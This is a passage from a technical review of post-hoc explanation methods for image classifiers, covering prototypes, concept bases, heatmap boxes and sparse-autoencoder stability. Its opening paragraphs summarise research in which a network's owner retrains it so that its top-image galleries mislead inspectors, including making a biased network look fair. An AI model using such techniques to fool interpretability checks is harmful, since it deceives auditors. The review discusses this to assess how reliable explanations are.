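The owner of a network can also change its galleries on purpose. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, a little further to push each channel's activation towards zero on its ten top images while keeping the network's predictions close to the original ones. In their example from the fifth convolutional layer, other images replaced all the original top images, but the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percent.

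A second attack promotes images of a chosen class into the galleries. A third tries to make a biased network's galleries look fair while leaving its decisions as unfair as before. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves limits on artificially generated visualisations, and these proofs extend to top images from a dataset. Someone could build a network in which a unit's top images do not match what it usually responds to.

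A change of basis can produce a different gallery without retraining, so whoever chooses U also influences which pictures appear. EPIC limits this freedom by fixing purity as the goal in advance. An auditor could remove the remaining risk by computing U independently, but that would not help if the developer had already altered the backbone, as Nanfack and colleagues did.

### From a grid cell to a box

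On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph turns 49 numbers into 50,176 by filling in smooth transitions between them. Carmichael and colleagues warn that the smooth result leads non-experts to believe the method has estimated the importance of every pixel.

The box depends on two assumptions. A cell must correspond to the matching place in the photograph, and its values must come mainly from the pixels there. An ordinary classification head needs neither assumption because it averages over positions, so shuffling the location vectors would move the boxes but leave every logit unchanged. Convolutional layers roughly preserve the layout of an image, so the first assumption is often reasonable.

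The second is more doubtful. A position's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect its values. Carmichael and colleagues pointed out that it covers the whole image in most of the backbones that earlier prototype networks used. Even the lowest average, for VGG19, was about 70% of the image. Their paper is about networks with built-in prototypes, but these figures describe the backbones, so they also apply when a post-hoc method explains a network with the same backbone.

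Carmichael and colleagues tested whether heatmaps mark the right pixels by starting from an image of random pixels and restoring the photograph in the order that each map ranked its pixels. In one version of their own prototype network, built on VGG13, a map based on receptive fields recovered the original similarity score after 13% of the pixels were restored. The enlarged grid needed 84%, and it also needed more pixels than the receptive-field map on the other nine backbones they tried. Their PixPNet makes boxes more meaningful by using backbones with smaller receptive fields, but this can reduce accuracy. A version whose average field covered 9.7% of the image reached 75.3% accuracy on bird photographs, while one whose field covered 70.4% reached 80.1%.

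A receptive field shows only which pixels can affect a prototype's similarity score, and many of them may have very little effect. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by blackening image pixels. They tested two networks with built-in prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They chose the pixels with a method that traces a similarity score back through the network. In ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, blackening less than 2% of the image removed 80% of a prototype's score on average. The same drop in ProtoTree took around 7%. A small area can therefore determine most of the score even when the receptive field covers the whole image.

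The enlarged grid often missed that area. In ProtoTree, blackening the pixels it ranked highest lowered the score hardly more than blackening random ones. The resulting boxes also made the network look biased, because 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show mainly background instead of a bird, compared with 0.5% under the tracing method. The difference was much smaller for a ProtoPNet trained on cropped photographs (2.1% against 1.4%), probably because a box is less likely to miss a bird that fills the picture.

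In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) drew the box around the top 10% of the enlarged grid, then altered only pixels outside it, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the prototype's activation. If the box contained all the evidence, these changes would have no effect. In one example, the activation fell by 75%, and in another the box moved to a different place. Of the four built-in networks they tested, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most measures and TesNet the least.

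The study reduced the problem by training the networks to give similar activation maps whether or not the area outside the box was hidden, which increased training time by about 40%. This remedy does not suit methods that freeze the backbone, such as InfoDisent, whose three authors all worked on the study.

Both studies cover only networks with built-in prototypical parts, so their percentages do not apply to EPIC or InfoDisent. The tests could be used on both methods, because they need only a channel's activation and a way to calculate how it responds to changes in each pixel. But Sacha and colleagues' test measures how much the surroundings can change an activation in the worst case, not how much they contributed to it in the original photograph.

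### Colour, shape and texture in one patch

Even a perfectly placed box around a blue jay's head contains colour, shape and texture, and the channel might respond to only one of them. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025) separates out colour with a built-in network that has two branches. The first receives a greyscale photograph, so it can use only shape and texture. The second receives a shrunken colour copy and processes each pixel separately, so it can use only colour. The network multiplies the two results at each position, so a head that matches at 0.9 in shape and texture and 0.8 in colour scores 0.72.

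Pach and colleagues then randomly shifted the hues of bird photographs while keeping the brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. This showed a dependence on colour that no one could have seen from its patches alone. LucidPPN's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, while its greyscale branch stayed at 80.3%. On car models, adding the colour branch did not change accuracy, since the same model comes in many colours.

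LucidPPN illustrates each part with greyscale patches, a colour bar and colour patches. When 40 people used only these pictures to rate how much colour had influenced a prediction, they did no better than chance. They did 23% better with the numerical scores for each branch.

In a second study with 90 people, those who saw LucidPPN's explanations predicted its decisions more accurately than those who saw PIP-Net's. But a single-branch version that did not separate colour helped people about as much, so the benefit came mostly from showing the same body parts in the same order for every class. Separating colour also lowered accuracy on birds from 86.6% to 81.5%. LucidPPN cannot separate shape from texture.

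Its architecture can't be used to explain an existing network, but the hue test can. Someone could shift the hues of the five patches in a gallery and measure the factor's activation again. If a factor labeled "blue head" stayed just as active on a green head, the label would be wrong to include "blue".

Gu and colleagues change the factor instead of the photograph. They raise or lower it at the positions where it is most active, then use a separate network to turn the altered features back into an image. In one case, two factors had nearly identical top images and regions, but the altered images showed that one concerned the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Adding altered images to the top examples helped the AI judge in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and hurt it in the other by 3.3 points. Adding images with low activation helped more.

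### Generating pictures instead of retrieving them

Retrieval needs photographs to search, which can be a problem if the training data are private, as they often are in medicine. ProDG, the later method of Borycki and colleagues, instead generates its pictures with FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model. *DiG-IN* (2023) had already used an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron, and to edit real photographs to raise or lower its activation. ProDG adds the change of basis, so it has to find the channels and their pictures at the same time.

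FLUX generates images for each of the classifier's class names, and ProDG measures the purity of every original channel on these images. The class name whose images give a channel the highest purity becomes that channel's anchor.

FLUX doesn't draw from words directly. Two text encoders first convert a prompt into numbers, and the larger encoder produces 512 × 4,096 of them, or about 2.1 million. ProDG keeps the anchor's numbers fixed and adds an offset that it can train:

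prompt = anchor + offset + random noise

ProDG also learns how large the noise should be, so a channel can have several different pictures. To keep the task manageable, it builds the larger offset from two narrow tables with about 590,000 numbers in total. The prompt bank consists of the anchors, offsets and noise levels for all channels.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, ProDG freezes the prompts, generates images for randomly chosen channels, and adjusts the rotation U to increase purity. In the second, it freezes U and adjusts the prompts to reduce

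loss = −(average purity) + 0.5 × (size of the offsets) + 0.1 × (similarity of the two images)

The first term favours images in which the channel dominates at its peak. The second, the average squared value of the offsets, keeps each prompt close to its class name. The third compares two images of the same channel by the angle between their averaged feature vectors, and discourages the generator from drawing nearly the same picture every time. (As printed, the paper's formula has an extra minus sign that would reward low purity. This looks like a misprint, because the text describes the opposite.)

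Each batch contains 16 images, two for each of eight channels. Training runs for 15,000 steps, and the first 1,500 adjust only U. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 channels, each prompt therefore gets at most about 53 updates on average. This is not many for 590,000 numbers, so the anchor probably influences the final picture strongly.

To explain a photograph, ProDG ranks the channels as EPIC does and generates images for the top few. It marks the relevant area with a heatmap that multiplies two numbers at each position:

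H = P × M

P is the channel's share of the location vector's length, which is purity measured at every position, not just at the peak. M is the channel's value divided by its highest value in the image. ProDG enlarges H to the size of the image, applies a threshold of 80%, and draws a box around the largest connected area that remains.

Multiplying by P can move the box away from the place where the channel is strongest. Suppose two channels have the values (10, 10) at a beak and (8, 0) at a wing. At the beak, the first channel has a P of 0.71 and an M of 1, so H is 0.71. At the wing, it has a P of 1 and an M of 0.8, so H is 0.8. The heatmap peaks at the wing, although the beak adds more to the channel's average and therefore to its contribution. The box is best read as showing where the channel is both strong and distinct. It also has the same problems as the enlarged grid.

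### What "data-free" leaves out

Borycki and colleagues call ProDG "data-free" because it never uses the classifier's own photographs. But it does use the class names, and FLUX was trained on a large collection of images, so ProDG replaces one source of pictures with another that is harder to inspect. Its generated images show only what activates the channel among the things FLUX can generate near a particular class name. They don't prove that a real image activates the channel, as a retrieved photograph would.

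For example, if a channel responds to the texture of a shell and its anchor is "tortoise", ProDG will probably show whole tortoises. The head and legs would come from the prompt, and only the box would distinguish them from the part that matters to the channel. Borycki and colleagues' comparison of training goals supports this concern. When they removed the penalty that keeps prompts near their anchors, the images became less coherent, so some of the pictures' clarity comes from the class names. People in their user study could often match the pictures to the right photograph, but pictures that resemble the right class would help them do this whatever the channel responded to.

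A simple control would be to show the images that FLUX draws from the unmodified anchor beside the final ones and report the purity of both. The paper reports that images of the same channel differ, with an average score of at least 0.61 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. This rules out a generator that keeps drawing one picture, but it doesn't show that the varied pictures share the feature that activates the channel.

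Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if FLUX cannot draw the feature, and that specialised fields would need their own generator. This especially weakens the case for using the method when data is private. A hospital that wanted to explain a classifier of unusual scans would need a generator trained on similar scans, so someone would still have to obtain and share those scans or a model trained on them.

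Clean generated pictures could also hide a flaw in the original data. The VGG16 that partly recognises cartons by Chinese-character watermarks learned to do so from its training photographs. FLUX would probably not add watermarks to a picture of a carton, so a ProDG gallery might show only the box.

### Prototypes of whole predictions

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, found the same watermarks with PCX, a post-hoc method that does use the training photographs. In PCX, a prototype is a typical way of reaching a prediction, described by how much each of many concepts contributed, rather than a part such as a beak. A class can have several prototypes; flamingos standing in water, for instance, have their own.

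PCX treats each channel of a chosen layer as a concept. For every training image of a class, it passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each step among the values that produced it. This gives a vector ν with one relevance score per channel. PCX then describes all the vectors of the class as a mixture of several clusters:

p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

N is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, μ is the centre of a cluster, Σ describes how widely the relevance scores vary and which ones vary together, and λ is the cluster's share of the class. Each centre is a prototype, and the training image closest to it serves as its picture.

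For a new prediction, PCX calculates the log-likelihood, log p(ν). A low value means the network reached the label in an unusual way. The difference ν − μ shows which concepts the network used more or less than normal. In one photograph labelled "flamingo", feathers had about their usual relevance, but water had 2.0 percentage points more than in the prototype and the colour red had 3.0 points less.

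How unusual this is depends on how much each concept normally varies. If the standard deviation were 1 point for red and 2 points for water, and the two varied independently, the missing red would lower the log-likelihood by 4.5 and the extra water by only 0.5. PCX can therefore flag a moderate deviation in a normally stable concept without flagging the same deviation in a concept that varies more.

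When Dreyer and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, the likelihood separated images of one animal class from those of similar classes better when it was computed from relevance than from activation. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, relevance scored 78.8, against 57.7 for each channel's highest activation and 60.8 for its average. PCX also selects the example images for each concept by relevance. This avoids images that activate a channel strongly without affecting the prediction, but a few top examples still cannot show the channel's whole range.

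The method also detected photographs from unrelated datasets. With networks trained on birds, it averaged 98.0 on the same scale, compared with 92.0 for checking the network's confidence in its label. With networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, an existing detection method did slightly better, but it did not show which concepts were unusual.

PCX is harder to apply to classes with few images. The last convolutional layer of a VGG16 has 512 channels, so Σ has 131,328 different entries for each cluster, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce. They also use the raw channels for simplicity, so one "concept" may mix several features. Their formulas allow a change of basis, so EPIC's channels could replace the raw ones.

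A prediction with a high likelihood is normal for the network, but the reason behind it may still be bad. The watermark was the most relevant concept in the prototype for "carton", so a carton that the VGG16 recognised by its watermark would count as ordinary. People can find such flaws by inspecting the prototypes. Inspection also revealed buses among ImageNet's "passenger cars" and tigers among its "tiger cats". PCX did not flag a blurred photograph from an unrelated dataset that the VGG16 labelled "Windsor tie". Many training photographs of Windsor ties have a low resolution, and blur was the most relevant concept in both the photograph and the prototype.

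## Whether the factors are the network's own

Two people could rewrite the last layer of the same ResNet-50 with different matrices and publish different reasons for the same prediction, without changing any logit. The logit of 10.5 in the two-channel example was split in three such ways, and the residual in Tan and colleagues' method can be assigned to the head or to the wing. Choosing between sets of factors therefore requires a criterion other than the output, and that criterion depends on what it means for a set to be right.

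### What "right" could mean

The claim that a network has a factor for crests could mean three things. The weakest is that some weighted sum of the feature channels rises when a crest is visible. A stronger claim is that the network's later steps use this sum as a unit, so removing it would disrupt decisions about crests and little else. The third, which is about the world, is that the sum tracks one thing that really varies between birds rather than a blend of crests, redness and tree bark.

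Saha and colleagues found a clear case of information that can be read from a network but that the network doesn't use. They trained small recurrent networks to report either the motion or the colour in noisy input, depending on a cue. A single direction in the network's internal state predicted the strength of the motion well (an R² of 0.77, where 1 is perfect). But deleting that direction at every step changed accuracy by less than half a percent, presumably because other directions carried the same information. They then used an invertible matrix to learn a 15-dimensional subspace for motion. Deleting this subspace reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%.

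The claim about use is hard to apply to EPIC because so little happens after the final feature map. Inside the backbone, ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes individual channels different from mixtures of channels. By contrast, the classification head only averages and applies a linear layer, so the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. With 200 bird species and 2,048 channels, A has only 200 rows, so at least 1,848 independent directions have no effect on any logit. But the head does not divide the directions that do affect the logits into separate factors, such as one for a crest and another for a wing. Evidence for particular factors has to come from how the backbone produces them or from what they correspond to in photographs.

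### When the data determine the factors

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) treats the claim about the world most thoroughly. In one example, a ResNet-50 misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. The explanation attributed part of the error to darkness, and most of the training photographs of jack-o'-lanterns turned out to have dark backgrounds. An explanation that blended darkness with another concept could have hidden this.

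Suppose that K numbers, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, determine everything of interest in an image. Call this list z. An unknown process g turns it into an image, and the trained network turns the image into a list of K features, e. Leemann and colleagues assume that

e = Dz

where D is an unknown invertible matrix. Each cause then has its own direction in feature space, given by a column of D. A method sees only the features and has to find a matrix M such that

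Me = PSz

where P changes the order of the causes and S changes their scales. The factors are identifiable if the method's assumptions guarantee this result.

The equation e = Dz does not uniquely determine D and z. For any invertible matrix B, the causes Bz and the matrix DB⁻¹ produce the same features, since B⁻¹ and B cancel. EPIC's logits stay the same for the same reason. Ordinary training doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a supervised classifier can at best recover the underlying variables up to linear mixing. This makes e = Dz a reasonable starting point, but leaves D unknown.

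Leemann and colleagues give conditions under which two methods recover the underlying causes. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated. It recovers the causes if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions in the feature space. The variances must differ because a cloud of points with equal spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require perpendicular directions, but the causes must be fully independent, and at most one can follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Several independent Gaussian causes, once rescaled to equal variance, form a round cloud that also looks the same after any rotation.

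Prototypical parts are rarely independent, because each species has its own combination of wing colour and head colour. Leemann and colleagues therefore propose two criteria that allow the causes to be correlated. Both use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change a feature.

The disjoint mechanism criterion assumes that each cause affects its own set of pixels, as a beak and a wing do, though the set may differ from image to image. It also assumes that the network ignores pixel changes that no cause could produce. Under these assumptions, M is correct, apart from order and scale, if the gradients of the new features do not overlap.

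The two-channel example shows why. Suppose D has the columns (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the first cause depends only on beak pixels and the second only on wing pixels. The first channel then has a gradient of 3 at the beak and 4 at the wing, and the second has 4 and 3. The example's invertible matrix changes these to 1 and 0 for one new channel, and 0 and 1 for the other. Any matrix that still mixed the two causes would leave some channel responding to both the beak and the wing. Seeking high purity could have led to the same matrix whatever the two patches showed, but here the causes' dependence on different pixels is a reason to choose it.

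A bird's colour and size break this assumption because they affect many of the same pixels. The independent mechanism criterion requires only that the gradients be perpendicular, so they can overlap if their products sum to zero over the image. This weaker condition can allow more than one answer. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky with two causes, "left sky" and "right sky". If both always affect their pixels with the same strength, certain mixtures of the two also satisfy the criterion. One such mixture is the brightness of the whole sky and the difference between left and right, whose gradients are also perpendicular. The paper's own alternative, "upper sky" and "lower sky", is not a mixture of this kind, because no weighted sum of the left and right brightness gives the brightness of the upper half. To rule out mixtures, the proof requires two images in which the relative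 strengths of the causes' gradients differ.

Both criteria behaved as predicted on artificial images. With three bars that changed brightness and a fourth that moved, the disjoint criterion recovered the causes perfectly, while the independent one failed because the gradients all had the same strength. With a single bar that changed colour, width and position, the independent criterion succeeded and the disjoint one failed.

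### A classifier with known causes

In a harder test, Leemann and colleagues used a small classifier with six features, trained on computer-generated scenes. Four two-valued properties, such as an object's shape and colour, determined which of eight classes a scene belonged to. They made two colours in the scene increasingly correlated, then scored each method from 0 to 1 on whether every factor it found matched exactly one cause.

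| Method | No correlation | Weakest correlation | Medium | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channels | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

ICA is clearly best when the causes are independent, as it assumes, but loses half its score when they are correlated. The disjoint criterion is best at every level of correlation, though its lead over ICA is small when the correlation is strongest (0.435 against 0.409). Leemann and colleagues suggest that the task becomes easier there because the two colours behave almost like one cause. No method scores above 0.44 with correlated causes, even in a simple artificial setting with six features.

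They also tried a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200-2011, where the true causes are unknown. They extracted 30 directions from a layer with 512 features and compared them with the dataset's 312 labelled attributes. One direction had white birds at one end and black birds at the other, and the disjoint criterion's directions usually matched attributes better than those from principal component analysis or ICA. But each direction was paired with whichever attribute fitted it best, so even an arbitrary direction would probably have matched one fairly well. The result is useful for comparing the methods, but it does not show that "white" is a separate cause in the theorem's sense.

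The assumptions are also hard to meet in larger networks. D is square, so there must be exactly as many causes as features. If photographs vary in more ways than the network has channels, no invertible matrix can give every cause its own channel. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images do not strictly satisfy either of their gradient criteria.

### Whether purity is enough

Borycki and colleagues justify EPIC's purity, which is not one of these criteria, as a measure of how well the channels are disentangled. They do not prove that maximising it recovers known causes. Like ICA, purity tends to favour channels that are usually weak and occasionally strong. If parts were independent and often appeared alone, maximising purity might well find them.

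When causes are correlated, it can rank the wrong answer above the right one. Suppose a network has two channels that already match the true causes, "head" and "red". Five photographs show a red head, with channel values (2, 2), five show a brown head, (1, 0), and five show a red berry, (0, 1). Both channels are highest on the red heads, where each has a purity of only 0.71.

An invertible U can replace "red" with "red minus head". The red heads then become (2, 0), the brown heads (1, −1) and the berries (0, 1). The first channel is still strongest on the red heads and the second is now strongest on the berries, so both have a purity of 1. But an explanation of a red-headed bird would no longer mention red, because the second channel is zero there. A 45-degree rotation, whose first channel combines "red" and "head", also has a higher average purity than the true causes, at 0.85.

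PiPS comes a little closer to the disjoint criterion because it rewards channels that are active in a small area, but it does not require different channels to respond to different pixels.

A post-hoc method could use the disjoint criterion directly, because M is invertible and could replace U without changing the logits. The main obstacle is size, since for a ResNet-50 and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradients of 2,048 features come to about 308 million numbers per image. It would take much less computation to check on a few images whether the gradients of the most important channels overlap in a matrix that EPIC has already trained.

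### Evidence that some bases are special

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network's own channels match labelled concepts better than a random rotation of them does. It compared the channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, and counted how many different concepts had a matching channel. A random rotation keeps all the information, but it reduced the count by about 80%. The original channels were therefore far from arbitrary, although Doumanoglou and colleagues' learned rotation of a ResNet-18 suggests that they are not always the best choice.

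Huang and Hahn got a different result for GPT-2. In their replacement test, its original axes did no better than a random rotation and far worse than the learned one. The difference from AlexNet makes sense because AlexNet applies ReLU to each channel, while Huang and Hahn studied the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that the coordinates of this stream are arbitrary. So GPT-2 seems to have special subspaces, but they do not line up with its axes.

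Saha and colleagues looked for such subspaces in vision models. They rendered 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles, then trained a matrix to put what images of the same scene share in one group of new channels ("content") and what images in the same style share in another ("style"). For each test image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each group. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer. A ratio of 1 means no separation. A style ratio of 16, for example, means neighbours in the style group were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content group.

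| Matrix | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders the original channels | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Invertible, with limited stretching | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Sorting the original channels into groups barely separates content from style. A rotation separates them moderately well and an invertible matrix does much better, which suggests that the two subspaces are not perpendicular. Most other architectures followed the same pattern. The main exceptions were the ResNets, where no type of matrix retrieved style well.

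An invertible matrix is flexible enough that it might create a separation the network does not have. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels to check for this, the ratios fell to about 1. They also tried to separate an image's exact content from its category. This failed too, as it should, because the content determines the category. In the recurrent networks, the learned matrices scored 0.261 for selective damage, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching.

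These controls are good evidence that the separation exists in the features. For the vision models, though, they are evidence only that content and style can be read from the features, because Saha and colleagues did not delete either subspace to test whether the classifier depended on it. They also used labels to learn the matrix, whereas EPIC has no labels for beaks or wings. Their results support allowing an invertible U, but without labels the extra freedom could also raise purity in unhelpful ways, as in the red-heads example.

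### Whether the same factors come back

Researchers can also rerun a method from a different random start. If the second run gives a different set of factors, at least one of the sets is partly the result of chance. The papers on EPIC, ProDG and PiPS do not appear to report such a comparison. Most of the evidence on repeated runs comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study both language and vision models.

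A sparse autoencoder rewrites a feature vector h in two steps:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets most of the values in z to zero. Each column of W₂ is a factor, and adding the factors, weighted by the values in z, gives ĥ, an approximation of h. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. There are usually many more factors than channels, so this is not a change of basis, and the approximation leaves a residual. Training starts from random numbers (the "seed"), and different seeds can lead to different factors.

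The order of the factors is arbitrary, so researchers have to ignore it when they compare two runs. *DUNE*, for instance, pairs the factors of one run one to one with those of the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible. It then averages the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 factors on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the factors appeared in runs with different seeds. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a similar problem in four large vision models, where small changes to the dataset could change the factors considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the features less well. *Archetypal SAE* addresses the instability by requiring every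 factor to be a weighted average of real feature vectors.

Brzozowski and Chung showed that the solution's apparent stability came from starting every run with the same factors, computed by clustering the data. They repeated the comparison on photographs of rabbits with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. On a scale where 0 means identical factors, ordinary autoencoders with random starts differed by 0.433 and archetypal ones with a shared start by 0.243. Ordinary autoencoders with the same shared start differed by only 0.068. In a language model, where both types started at random, the ordinary ones also converged faster. The vision test covers a single class of images, but the same concern applies to EPIC. If every run began with U equal to the identity matrix, the runs might agree simply because they shared a starting point.

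They also found that the usual similarity score can mislead. If the feature vectors have a large mean, they point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated factors look similar. In DINOv2, the cluster centres had an average similarity of 0.298, which fell to about zero once the researchers subtracted the mean. Similarity could be inflated in the same way for a ResNet's location vectors, which contain no negative numbers.

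More recent methods produce factors that agree better between seeds. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that the first step of an autoencoder partly caused the disagreement, because it has to estimate all the amounts in z at once. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for every input. Across two vision models (CLIP and DINOv2) and two language models, the factors from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six types of autoencoder. With 12,288 factors on CLIP, about 9,000 reappeared in other runs with a similarity above 0.7, compared with 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) also improved agreement between seeds in a language model by changing how the autoencoder trains.

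Choi and colleagues used artificial data with known factors to test whether agreement between runs indicates that a method has found the right factors. Methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover the true factors better, with a correlation of 0.90. But Choi and colleagues note that agreement alone does not establish that the factors are correct. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same result every time on the same data, whether or not that result is correct. Runs can also agree when many of the factors are redundant. On CLIP, the runs of one version of ConSDL agreed slightly more than those of the final version, but 5,564 of its factors were duplicates.

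Agreement also does not settle how finely to divide the features. With 3,072 factors, ConSDL found one for golden retrievers, but with 12,288 it found six related ones for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Both sizes may give repeatable factors, but an explanation would list one reason with the smaller set and up to six with the larger.

A factor that responds to clearly similar images may still not reappear when the autoencoder is trained again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues found that autoencoder factors respond to a narrower range of images than the network's original units. Their score for how narrow that range is broadly matched people's judgements, but it does not measure whether another run would find the same factors.

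### When a group is more reliable than its members

Factors that do not reappear when training is repeated are not always noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Most factors appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable factors harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable factors to compensate for their less frequent use.

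The unstable factors changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. Each run had apparently found the same region of the feature space and divided it differently. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that six measurements from a single run, including how crowded a factor's surroundings are, predict fairly well which factors will reappear in other runs (0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A method could therefore warn users about doubtful factors without training many times.

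If EPIC's channels behave similarly, it would be safer to report some of them as a group. Suppose three channels respond to different mixtures of a crest, an eye stripe and a beak, and contribute 2, 3 and 1 points to a logit. Another run might divide the same subspace so that they contribute 1, 1 and 4. If the remaining channels stay the same, the total is 6 both times, so the head's contribution of 6 points would be repeatable even though the 3 points attributed to the eye stripe would not.

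Training the same architecture twice is another source of variation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that for some types of model, including supervised classifiers, the features in intermediate layers are nearly the same across training runs, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. This result is encouraging for methods that learn their own basis, because U can absorb a rotation. The directions with the highest possible purity would be the same in both networks, though training might not find them.

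### Whether a useful description has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a set of autoencoder factors as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the complete list of features that the model really uses. Physicists similarly choose coordinates to suit the problem. For a block that weighs 10 newtons on a 30-degree slope, it is convenient to split the weight into 5 newtons along the slope and 8.7 newtons perpendicular to it. For a falling block, a vertical axis is simpler. Both choices lead to correct predictions, but neither split is a property of the weight itself.

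Having several descriptions is defensible in physics because physicists state their axes and don't attach importance to results that depend on them. The total force on a block and the block's motion are the same in any coordinates. For a network with the head described earlier, the logit and each position's share of it likewise don't depend on the basis. But a statement such as "the crest was the most important reason" can depend on it, because another basis with the same logits could put the wing first. Anyone who reports such a ranking should also say which rule chose the basis, and preferably whether other reasonable rules give the same ranking.

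How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. One basis can be enough to find a fault. Chormai and colleagues' subspace for Chinese-character watermarks led to a correction that partly worked, regardless of whether another method would have found the same subspace. Ruling out a fault is harder, because even if no channel in an EPIC explanation shows a watermark, the network may still rely on watermarks through small contributions from many channels. A different U might have combined those contributions into one channel.

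## Tests against the network's behaviour

Most automatic tests of prototypical parts change the input and check whether a factor behaves as its pictures suggest. They may substitute another photograph of the same species, add noise or remove a beak. These tests can distinguish between two sets of factors that produce the same logits and therefore have the same accuracy.

### Landing on the same body part

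In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) define two scores that use the body parts marked in CUB-200-2011. For each prototype and photograph, they draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the prototype's peak and note which of the 15 kinds of body part lie inside.

The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their class. With 30 photographs, the same part, such as the tail, must be in the box in at least 24. The stability score is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add random noise, averaged over prototypes.

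ProtoPNet scored only 15.1% to 31.6% on consistency, depending on the backbone, so more than two thirds of its prototypes failed. Tan and colleagues then used both scores to compare their factors, three per class, with six networks that have built-in prototypes. One of the six was a basic version of Huang and colleagues' network. The table adds the full version, which Tan and colleagues left out.

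| Backbone | Consistency: Tan | Best of the six | Huang, full version | Stability: Tan | Best of the six | Huang, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 62.3 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 79.5 | 66.3 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 62.1 | 76.0 | 65.7 | 70.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 67.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 71.8 |

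Tan and colleagues' factors score higher than the six for both consistency and stability on every backbone, except for stability on VGG-19 and consistency on DenseNet-161. Some of the margins are small. For consistency on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, the paper's text gives margins of 5.1 and 3.8 points, but its table shows 2.9 and 2.1. The full version of Huang and colleagues' network is more consistent than Tan and colleagues' factors on all five backbones, but less stable on four.

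This is a good result for a method that does not change the backbone. Huang and colleagues train their backbone to keep positions in the feature map aligned with positions in the photograph, which should help a prototype activate on the right part.

They also found that more accurate prototype networks generally had higher scores. That link does not hold for post-hoc methods, because Tan and colleagues' optimised division of the residual scores far higher than the proportional division, although both give the same logits and therefore the same accuracy. With five or ten factors per class, the optimised division even scored better than the initial NMF factors.

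### What the location scores miss

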